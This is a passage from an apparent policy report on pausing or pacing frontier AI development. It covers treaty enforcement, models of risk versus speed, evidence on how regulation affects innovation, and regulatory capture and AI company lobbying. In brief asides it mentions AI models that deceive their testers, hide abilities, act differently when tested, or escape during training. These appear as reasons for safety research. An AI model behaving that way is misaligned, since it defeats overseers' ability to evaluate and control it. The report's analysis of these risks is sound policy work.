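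The conclusion depends on how dangerous the governments believe the prize to be. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 50 to each of two states. A state that secretly breaks the agreement gains 100 if its system is safe and loses 400 if it is not. If the chance of disaster is *x*, cheating is worth

100 − 500*x*,

which is more than 50 only if *x* is below 10 per cent. Governments that put the danger higher would each prefer to keep the agreement as long as the other did. They would mainly need reassurance, and inspections could provide it.

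If both governments put the danger at 5 per cent, cheating is worth 75 and the agreement needs penalties as well. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors stop a secret project in time, after which the cheat returns to the 50 from restraint but pays a penalty. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed

25 × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

A penalty of about 10 is enough with the 72 per cent chance of detection from the earlier example, but it has to be about 67 if the chance is 27 per cent. Better evidence about the danger could therefore improve compliance as much as more inspectors would, because it changes what governments want. A government that thinks the danger is slight will still be tempted to break the treaty, whatever its terms.

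Severe penalties are also hard to impose on a great power. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and accepted sanctions rather than give up its weapons. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war as terrible as many of the disasters the treaty is meant to prevent. The draft treaty's military clause is therefore most credible against weak states, which are the least likely to build superintelligence.

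A related objection is that restraint would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up almost a quarter of that lead if every American developer copied it. An agreement between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before another country caught up. The short American lead is a reason against a long pause by one country, but not against an agreement that binds China.

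Stanton reports that Amodei wants to protect the American lead by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, denying it remote access to data centres and preventing the theft of models. If these measures lengthened the lead, American companies could go more slowly without losing it. But the measures could also make China less willing to cooperate. Balakrishnan has said that China is determined not to miss this technological revolution after missing an earlier one and suffering a century of humiliation. Chinese leaders have little reason to join an arrangement that keeps them permanently behind. The draft treaty offers China equal standing but sacrifices the American lead. Any proposal involving both countries has to choose between these aims or find a compromise, such as easing export controls in return for inspections.

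### Who would control the overseer

An institution strong enough to stop a dangerous project could also abuse its power. The draft treaty would have officials track chips, read training code and monitor researchers' careers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a successful superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Guterres is similarly concerned about power moving from states to a few companies, according to allAfrica.

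Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and the treaty would prevent it. If superintelligence is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to avert. Narrow legal powers, independent courts and emergency orders that expire would limit abuse, and the draft already includes a 30-day limit on emergency changes to its thresholds. However, its council includes only the two leading powers unless they choose to admit others. The arrangement would be easier to trust if an outside body could review the inspectors' conduct but could not relax the safety limits.

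Countries without frontier developers also have reason to object, because under the draft they could suggest amendments but not vote on them, and they would lose access to advanced chips if they refused to join. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that it could act quickly and that no agreement will work without the United States and China. They would offer other members security and access to AI for permitted uses. These benefits may persuade governments to sign, but two countries could still rewrite the rules those governments must follow.

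Balakrishnan argues that a lasting arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake. The UN can offer that more easily than a council of two states. The first Global Dialogue included 111 countries that had never taken part in a discussion about AI. A forum that large would be slow to change a computing limit in an emergency, so a small technical body could make urgent changes, which would lapse unless a wider assembly renewed them. The assembly would also decide how members shared the benefits.

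Wider participation would also improve the evidence. The UN's scientific panel says AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Testers in African and Caribbean countries can find failures that American and Chinese evaluators would miss. According to Xinhua, participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips so that more countries would have enough computing power to use and test AI. A strict treaty would require these pools to be in monitored facilities, but they would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

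## Whether binding rules would slow the search for safety solutions

A binding limit on AI would also apply to safety researchers. Under the draft treaty to halt frontier development, they could keep studying existing models but could not train the next generation. Whether the treaty would delay safety solutions as well as the danger depends on how much researchers can still learn from existing models.

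### How a rule could get in the way

Binding rules could slow safety research most directly by limiting access to models. Researchers studying how a model deceives its testers need a model that can deceive them. A rule that stops a company from training a stronger system, or from using it internally, also stops the company's safety team from examining it. Outside researchers need developers' permission, and a developer that fears heavy penalties may grant it less often. It is also hard to write a ban that covers only dangerous research. A method for seeing what happens inside a model might make the model both safer and cheaper to train, and the draft treaty would prohibit research into cheaper training.

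Compliance work can take time from people who would otherwise reduce risk. If a company has 50 safety researchers and ten of them spend the year filling in forms, it loses a fifth of its safety research. But if the law makes those ten people run a test that the company had been skipping, and they find a fault, the law has added to safety work.

High fixed costs can also reduce the number of teams trying different approaches. If each team had an independent 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 88 per cent with 20 teams and 41 per cent with five. The true difference would be smaller because real teams borrow each other's ideas. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having more firms made AI more dangerous, but a team can study safety without racing to build the strongest system. Regulators should therefore want few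 firms racing and many teams studying safety. A licence that costs the same for both is hardest on small safety teams.

Rules can also delay defensive uses of AI. A system that can break into a computer network can also find the weaknesses defenders need to fix, and a licensing rule delays both uses. The net effect depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from early access, which varies by capability.

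The last problem is stored-up computing power, often called an overhang. If developers' computing power doubles every six months and a two-year ban stops only training, they will have 16 times as much when the ban ends. They could then jump to a system they would otherwise have reached in several steps, and nobody would have studied the systems in between.

### What a delay can buy

Binding rules can also help the search for safety solutions by giving researchers more time before dangerous systems arrive. They can create demand for safety tools, because a developer that needs evidence of safety to get a licence will pay for good tests, much as the phase-out of CFCs gave chemical companies a reason to develop substitutes. Rules can also make companies share what they learn. A developer that catches its model hiding an ability has little commercial reason to tell its rivals, and without a duty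 to report, each rival may discover the same problem only by accident.

How much the extra time helps depends on what researchers can study in the meantime. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Amodei thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

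The comparison with bacteria undervalues early research. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found thousands of interpretable features in a tiny language model, and the company applied the same method to one of its commercial models the following year. Amodei's argument could also be used every year to justify waiting a little longer before slowing down, because researchers will presumably learn even more from next year's models than from this year's. His case for slowing down in 2026 therefore depends on his further claim that carrying on has become much more dangerous.

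Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that time is valuable but thinks Amodei asks for far too little of it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, this would probably also require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

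Some opponents of a pause expect safety research to stagnate without new models to test. They think much of the theory written before today's systems existed was useless or misleading, and that a pause would lead researchers back to that kind of theorizing. This concern is fair for a pause lasting decades, but less convincing for one of a year or two, when researchers would still have plenty to learn from existing models, which they barely understand.

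### A two-year delay worked through

Suppose that a developer could launch a powerful system now with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. A two-year delay reduces the risk to

10 × 0.8² = 6.4 per cent.

If the rule that imposes the delay also halves the rate of safety progress, research removes only a tenth of the risk each year. The risk still falls to 8.1 per cent, so the rule is worthwhile on safety grounds.

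An outsider changes the result. Suppose that a less careful developer, beyond the reach of the rule, might launch first at a 15 per cent risk, and let *q* be the chance that it does. The delay backfires if

(1 − *q*) × 6.4 + *q* × 15 > 10,

which is true once *q* exceeds about 42 per cent. With halved progress, the threshold is about 28 per cent. The last column of the table assumes that researchers publish their findings and that the outsider uses them, so that its risk falls at the same rate.

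| Effect of the rule on safety research | Risk after two years | Delay backfires if the outsider's chance exceeds | The same, with shared findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds it up (30% of risk removed a year) | 4.9% | 50% | Never |
| No effect (20%) | 6.4% | 42% | Never |
| Halves it (10%) | 8.1% | 28% | 47% |
| Stops it | 10% | 0% | 0% |

If safety findings are shared and progress is normal, the outsider's own risk falls to 9.6 per cent, so the delay helps even if the outsider is certain to launch first. Publishing safety research can therefore matter more than keeping the lead, provided the findings don't also speed up the outsider.

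Scher and colleagues estimate that the American lead is six months, which a two-year delay would probably erase. A three-month delay would be much less likely to erase it, but would also remove much less risk.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom favours a short pause late in development under many assumptions, but he also lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Readers replied to most of them when he published the paper online.

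| What Bostrom fears | The reply |
|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse a later one | This might have been true in 2023 but is unlikely in 2026 |
| Rules turn into box-ticking, or work moves underground, to armies or to less cooperative states | These are ways of failing to pause, and do not make acceleration any safer |
| Some parties to an agreement cheat, or accuse others of cheating | Again, this would be a failed pause |
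| Chips and algorithms keep improving, and AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | A successful pause would stop that progress too |
| People face existing dangers for longer, without better AI to reduce them | Better AI could just as easily add to the dangers |
| Recession and pessimism set in | The world economy prospered without advanced AI |
| Enforcement leads towards totalitarian rule | Controls on nuclear and chemical weapons did not |
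| Campaigns polarise opinion, and AI companies close ranks | This is already happening |
| A short pause becomes permanent | A pause should last until there is a consensus to end it |

Bostrom also worries that if governments ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, people will stop listening to those who gave the warning.

The reply that many of these outcomes are "failed" pauses is correct but does not help a government much, because a government can attempt a pause but cannot guarantee its success. It should take the chance of failure into account, as it should with a plan to continue development and hope that safety research keeps up. The reply about permanence partly supports the objection, because a pause that ends only with a consensus may never end. Bostrom suggests this could happen if those in charge decide to wait a little longer when the launch date arrives, and then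 reason the same way at every later date.

The replies are stronger on enforcement, at least while AI depends on large data centres that governments can find. Bostrom accepts that the danger varies with the kind of pause. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using some of its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer and involves politics, while under a worldwide ban development could not continue anywhere, even if the ban proved to be a mistake. He also grants that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

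### When faster growth could be safer

Bostrom's list is mostly about pauses that go wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, go further and argue that even a perfectly enforced slowdown can make a catastrophe more likely. They begin with "state risk", the danger of living at a given level of technology. Let *A* be that level, δ(*A*) the chance of catastrophe per year at that level, and *v* the speed at which technology advances. The total risk that people accumulate is

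*X* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*v* d*A*,

and the chance of surviving is e^(−*X*). Because speed is in the denominator, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. Suppose that the world must pass through a 20-year stretch of technology with a 1 per cent risk each year. The chance of catastrophe on the way is about 18 per cent, but if people cross the same stretch in ten years it is under 10 per cent. Stopping halfway would leave them exposed to the 1 per cent risk indefinitely.

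This helps only if the yearly risk eventually declines towards zero, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that risk may eventually decline because safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk rises at first and falls later, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution and income. In their model, people have a chance of lasting survival only if Jones's curvature *γ* is above 1.

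Faster technological progress can bring only a small benefit. In the main simulation, the risk is 0.1 per cent a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years. Civilisation has a 65 per cent chance of surviving, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument is also weaker when the danger comes from developing something new, called transition risk. If each invention carries a fixed risk, speed makes no difference to the total. If hurrying makes each step more dangerous, faster progress can raise the total, although richer societies may respond with enough extra caution to offset this. A complete stop is safest when all the risk comes from new inventions. People who fear that a new AI system will escape during training are worried about transition risk, while concerns about the misuse of systems already on the market are closer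 to the first model.

For AI policy, the most important condition is that the acceleration must be balanced, bringing safety measures forward along with the dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case where this fails. Suppose that the yearly risk equals *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time in years, so that safety measures improve over time at a rate that does not depend on how fast technology advances. If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total risk *X* is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, *X* is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. A race in AI may resemble this case, since laws, institutions and some kinds of safety research will not speed up just because AI does.

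*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that people might not respond in time. If they hand control to AI systems with fixed values before realising that growth has become dangerous, they may underestimate the risk and never take the precautions the curve depends on.

Using a revised version of the model, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. That is a good argument against stagnation, but it doesn't imply that AI should advance as fast as possible. The 2024 version also states explicitly that its argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies. In the model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads them to regulate strictly sooner.

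### Promising both safety and speed

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can use one rule to limit both the danger of AI and the delay in developing it. The risk ceiling limits the risk of catastrophe in each month. The development deadline limits how late AI may reach any level of ability, so that a rival cannot overtake the leading developer.

In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects against all later systems. The monthly danger is

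(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the danger of running the current system, *v* is the speed of progress and *k* is the danger added by each unit of progress. The first term is state risk and the second is transition risk. Nobody has measured how much safety knowledge a month of research produces, and the regulator has to write the rule before finding out.

Gan takes the numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. These figures are judgements and are much gloomier than most forecasts. Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard rate of about 0.049 a month, or a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe in a month, and the deadline at 12 months' delay.

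Running the final system without safety knowledge would by itself create about 57 times the danger that the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the research gets all the computing power, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If research is less than about 57 per cent (17.2/30) as productive as assumed, no rule can ensure that the laboratory meets both the ceiling and the deadline.

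Gan proposes that the laboratory spend up to a year on safety research alone and then resume development on its original timetable. Because computing power quadruples during that year, the laboratory can do the planned research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for, compared with Gan's assumption | Can the regulator promise both? | Cost to customers over five years | Remaining risk |
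|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | – | – |
| 57% to 69% | Nobody knows | – | – |
| 69% | Yes, after a year of safety research | 13% of services | 8% |
| 100% | Yes, after 7.5 months | 4.1% of services | 8% |

The burden comes early. In the third row, customers get nothing until month 30. Evidence that safety research is productive would make the same promise much less burdensome, which is a good reason to measure that productivity before writing the law.

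When safety research is less productive than assumed, the ceiling still limits the danger, but the delay grows to 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Rules that fix how a laboratory divides its computing power keep the timetable but let the danger vary. If safety research achieves nothing, one such rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at dangerous levels without learning how to protect anyone. A government that fears losing a race more than it fears AI will prefer fixed shares of computing power, and one that fears AI more will prefer the ceiling.

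Gan's results also complicate the common belief that a computing overhang must make a pause dangerous. In the model, a 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the risk by almost five points even if nobody learns anything, because the laboratory later uses its extra computing power to pass quickly through the most dangerous levels. This holds only if the danger of each step doesn't depend on how fast the laboratory takes it. People who worry about an overhang think it does, and Gan agrees that the result could then reverse.

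Gan's model gives little support to the other belief, that a pause should come late because better models teach researchers more. Under Gan's main assumptions, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the risk from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later date does better. Starting at once is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting about nine months is clearly better only if half of the early knowledge also loses its value as AI advances, and even then the remaining risk falls only from 30 to 27 per cent. These results suggest that Amodei's case for slowing down would apply from the moment AI can automate its own development. They do not vindicate a pause in 2023, because the model begins with much more advanced AI than existed that year.

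The model assumes that the laboratory obeys and that the regulator can measure danger month by month. The second assumption is especially doubtful when systems behave differently when tested. Gan also treats the rival as a fixed deadline, so the model cannot account for a rival speeding up when the leader slows down.

### What regulation has done to innovation elsewhere

Nobody has measured what binding AI rules do to safety research, but economists have measured how other regulations affect innovation. The longest dispute is over American drug regulation. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the law to predict how many new drugs companies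 would have introduced without it. The prediction stayed close to the earlier average of about 42 a year, but the actual number fell to about 16. Peltzman concluded that the law had caused the drop and cost patients as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their medicines.

Critics pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962 and that a simple count gives a minor variation as much weight as a breakthrough. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) also disputed how Peltzman valued the law's benefits. A government review eventually found that roughly 1,050 of about 3,400 older products did not work, so patients had been wasting a lot of money on them.

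Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) compares the United States with Britain, where the rules were less strict. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. That suggests American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, but other causes must explain much of the decline.

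Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021) has a cleaner design. It compares French firms on either side of 50 employees, the size at which many extra labour rules begin to apply, including a duty to set up a works council. The share of firms that patented dropped sharply just below this threshold, and when demand for their products rose, those firms increased their patenting less than others did. Growing would have brought them under the rules, so they had less reason to innovate. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5 to 6 per cent, and that the losses are mostly small improvements rather than major inventions. However, the economy-wide estimate comes from a model, and some firms near the threshold may under-report their staff.

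The largest figures come from the GDPR, the European Union's 2018 data protection law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Most of the apps that left had few users. But nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so fewer attempts also mean fewer successes, and the paper estimates that consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps in the long run. The study's weakness is that it has no good comparison group, because the law affected apps far beyond Europe, and that Google was changing its own rules for apps in the same period.

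Regulation can also direct innovation towards the problem it addresses. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules prompt firms to innovate, sometimes by enough to repay the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis, and the evidence that rules prompt innovation is much better than the evidence that the innovation repays the cost. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that when American industries' spending on complying with pollution rules rose by 1 per cent, their research spending later rose by about 0.15 per cent, but they found no clear increase in patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre, in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), matched firms in the EU's carbon market with similar firms outside it. They found that the market increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 per cent among the firms it covered,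 without reducing their other patents.

The carbon study is the most relevant to AI because it counted low-carbon inventions, the solutions that the rule was meant to encourage. The other studies count all innovation, whether or not it made anyone safer. A rule could reduce AI research as a whole and still increase safety research. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory normally devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety. If a law raised that share to 10 per cent while reducing total research by 6 per cent, as in France, safety research would rise by 88 per cent. If the law reduced total research by about 60 per cent, the drop that Peltzman attributed to the drug law, safety research would fall by about 20 per cent.

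The GDPR and French results are most relevant to small teams, which have the least money for lawyers. Rules that apply only to a few giant developers should cause far fewer exits. The drug study is a better guide to a strict licence, under which a developer must prove its case before every release. But drug companies could run trials with a known method, whereas AI developers would also have to invent the tests. That would make a licence more expensive and a good test more valuable to its inventor.

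### Rules that leave room for safety research

The simplest remedy is an exemption for research. The EU's AI Act already excludes systems that developers build solely for scientific research and development. Such an exemption would be dangerously wide for frontier AI, because a system can escape from a laboratory without anyone releasing it, and developers could describe almost any project as safety research. A narrower exemption could depend on conditions that inspectors can check, such as a secure site, a limit on computing power and publication of the safety findings. In the earlier example, an exemption that restored normal safety progress would raise the point at which delay backfires from 28 to 42 per cent.

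Outside researchers also need access to the strongest models, including ones the public cannot use. EU law already lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, and a similar right could cover AI. Researchers could work on the developer's own computers, which would reduce the risk of theft. Amodei's embedded evaluators would partly meet this need, but their main job is to check one company's practices. A university team with an unusual theory needs permission to test it, and legal protection if the results embarrass the company.

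Regulatory sandboxes can reduce the cost of compliance for small teams, and the AI Act requires every member state to provide one. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), found that British financial firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering a sandbox. This suggests that investors liked the arrangement, but it doesn't show whether the products were safer. For AI, a sandbox suits defensive tools with limited powers, such as a program that searches a hospital's software for weaknesses.

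An expiry date makes a pause less likely to become permanent, but it also lets developers know how long they have to stockpile chips. If the ban ends overnight, the result could be the sudden jump in capabilities that people fear from an overhang. It would be safer to raise the limit in steps and give researchers time to study each new generation of systems before developers train the next.

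## Regulatory capture under fixed and flexible rules

Regulatory capture means steering regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Companies will lobby over research exemptions, places in sandboxes and higher computing limits because each is worth money to somebody. Critics of strict licensing expect large AI developers to use licensing against smaller rivals, while critics of adjustable rules expect the same developers to weaken the rules at each review.

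### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation, because a government can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keep out competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new major airline start since Congress created the board in 1938. Stigler also found that American states in the 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for lorries where lorries competed most directly with railways and where fewer farmers owned one.

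Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the public so rarely stops this. Suppose a rule brings five companies $1 billion a year and costs 300 million consumers $1.5 billion. Each company gains $200 million and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while each consumer loses $5, which is too little to fight over. With a catastrophic risk, the stake per person is much larger, about $10,000 for a tenth of a percentage point of risk on Jones's figures. But one person's letter to Congress changes almost nothing, and people who don't write get the same protection as those who do, so most still leave the work to others.

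Industries also find allies with better motives. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly welcomed the laws because they closed legal sellers for a day. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI. He called people who fear the technology the Baptists and executives who want protection from competitors the bootleggers. The comparison shows who gains from a law, but not whether the concerns behind it are justified.

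Regulators can be captured without being corrupt, because a regulator who gets nearly all her information from one industry will tend to see problems as that industry does. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), a study of American rules on toxic air pollution, Wagner, Barnes and Peters found that industry had more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with the regulator as public-interest groups did before the regulator published its proposals. The legal scholar James Kwak adds that regulators may defer to people they admire, know socially or see as similar to themselves. AI regulation is especially exposed to capture. Reuel and Undheim observe in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) that most of the expertise is inside the industry, partly because universities cannot afford the computing power. They favour adaptive rules but still list capture among the risks.

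### What would count as proof

An industry's support for a rule, or its profit from one, does not establish capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter sets a higher standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which he edited with David Moss. Anyone alleging capture must describe the public interest in a way that others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

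Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak when the regulation does less good than it should but still more good than harm.

Capture can make regulation stricter or weaker. The airlines Stigler described wanted strict control of entry, whereas other industries try to weaken regulation, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Tobacco shows how hard it can be to judge a company that asks for strict rules. Philip Morris, which sold about half of all American cigarettes, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. Public-health groups also supported the bill, for good reasons.

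Some kinds of evidence can help to separate these motives in an AI company.

| What to look at | Keeping rivals out | Weakening the rules | Concern about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the company proposes | High fixed costs, with exemptions for existing systems | Exemptions that cover its own systems | Costs that rise with the danger, including its own |
| Who would check compliance | Strict checks on newcomers, few afterwards | Evaluators whom the company chooses and pays | Outsiders with real power over the company |
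| Its view after it loses its lead | Support fades | Opposition continues | Support continues |
| Private documents | Talk of rivals' costs | Talk of its own costs | Talk of the danger |

A company may have all these motives at once. Private documents are the best evidence of them, but outsiders seldom see those documents until a lawsuit or a leak.

### What AI companies want from government

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Because these were a small group's opinions about what might happen, they are evidence of how industry might influence policy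 but don't prove that capture has occurred.

Companies have spent much more since then. The table combines figures from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* and Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

| Who | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
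| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | Highest of any Big Tech firm that quarter |
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million | Much as in earlier years |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million | Much as in earlier years |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |
| 11 technology companies and their trade associations | January to March | $20 million | – |

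*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the second quarter Anthropic alone was spending more on lobbying than the chipmaker Nvidia. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes a further spike in the third quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties.

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million in campaign money before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is about 30 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. The money went to super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on such spending, thinks the donors are copying the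 cryptocurrency industry's campaign against strict oversight.

The donors want different things. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues for mandatory outside testing of every model above a computing threshold. He bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and promises substantial financial backing for it.

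A threshold of this kind exempts small companies, which counts against the theory that it is meant to keep them out. It could still hurt a challenger near the frontier. If testing costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 10 per cent for one with sales of $500 million. But if the challenger must also spend $1 billion on a training run, testing adds only 5 per cent to that cost, so most of the barrier to entry comes from training.

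Some executives may simply want predictable rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now call his improvised controls worse than anything Biden proposed. In the summer of 2026, the administration's export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. After such an experience, a company could prefer a strict written law to a lenient government that changes its mind.

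The best-documented attempt to weaken an AI rule concerns the European Union's AI Act. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", according to documents *Time* magazine obtained and published in June 2023. The European Parliament's draft left out the wording OpenAI had opposed and included some changes it had suggested. A month before the documents appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate to license the most capable models. The evidence doesn't settle whether the changes to the draft harmed the public, and the final Act still put separate duties on general-purpose models.

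### Motives in the pacing debate

Amodei's plan to slow frontier development is the hardest case, because Anthropic, which wants the rules, is also a leader in the race. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which wants the government to make its rivals adopt practices it already follows. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks he puts commercial ambition ahead of his worry, since he has not delayed selling shares to the public.

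Karpf's more detailed objection concerns the evaluators who would work inside each company. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An AI evaluator would work beside employees whose salaries start at around $400,000. If the evaluator earns a fifth of that, Karpf expects them to apply for a job at the company sooner or later. If the evaluator earns as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

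Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of capture. He also wants governments to require other frontier companies to have embedded evaluators. That partly answers Karpf, since a legal requirement would have the force that voluntary monitoring lacks, but it leaves open who pays.

Carpenter's standard doesn't so far support a finding of capture here. People cannot agree on what pace would serve the public because they disagree about the danger. No binding limit on pace exists, so policy has not yet shifted. Anthropic has acted to promote its plan, but even Karpf does not allege that the safety argument is a pretence.

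The design of a limit could be better evidence of capture than its sponsor's sincerity. Suppose one company is six months ahead. If every company must wait two weeks before using a new model for research, the leader keeps its lead. If the law instead stops everyone at the same level of ability, the followers catch up within six months. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which fits the first design better. A self-interested leader would want those terms, but anyone who needed the leader's consent would also offer them.

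The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all welcomed the proposal, which complicates Karpf's charge. Their support would be odd if the proposal's main effect were to keep them behind Anthropic. Fear of a race, or a shared interest in keeping newcomers out, would better explain it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts also cite fear of a race to explain the July statement on pacing, which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed.

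Companies in a dangerous race and companies in a cartel both profit from joint restraint, so the fact that they profit doesn't show which kind they are. The type of activity they restrain is better evidence. An agreement to delay risky training need not affect the price or supply of existing products, but a cartel would gain little from an agreement that left both unchanged.

### The lawsuit and the antitrust waiver

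Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other three companies' leaders responded favourably.

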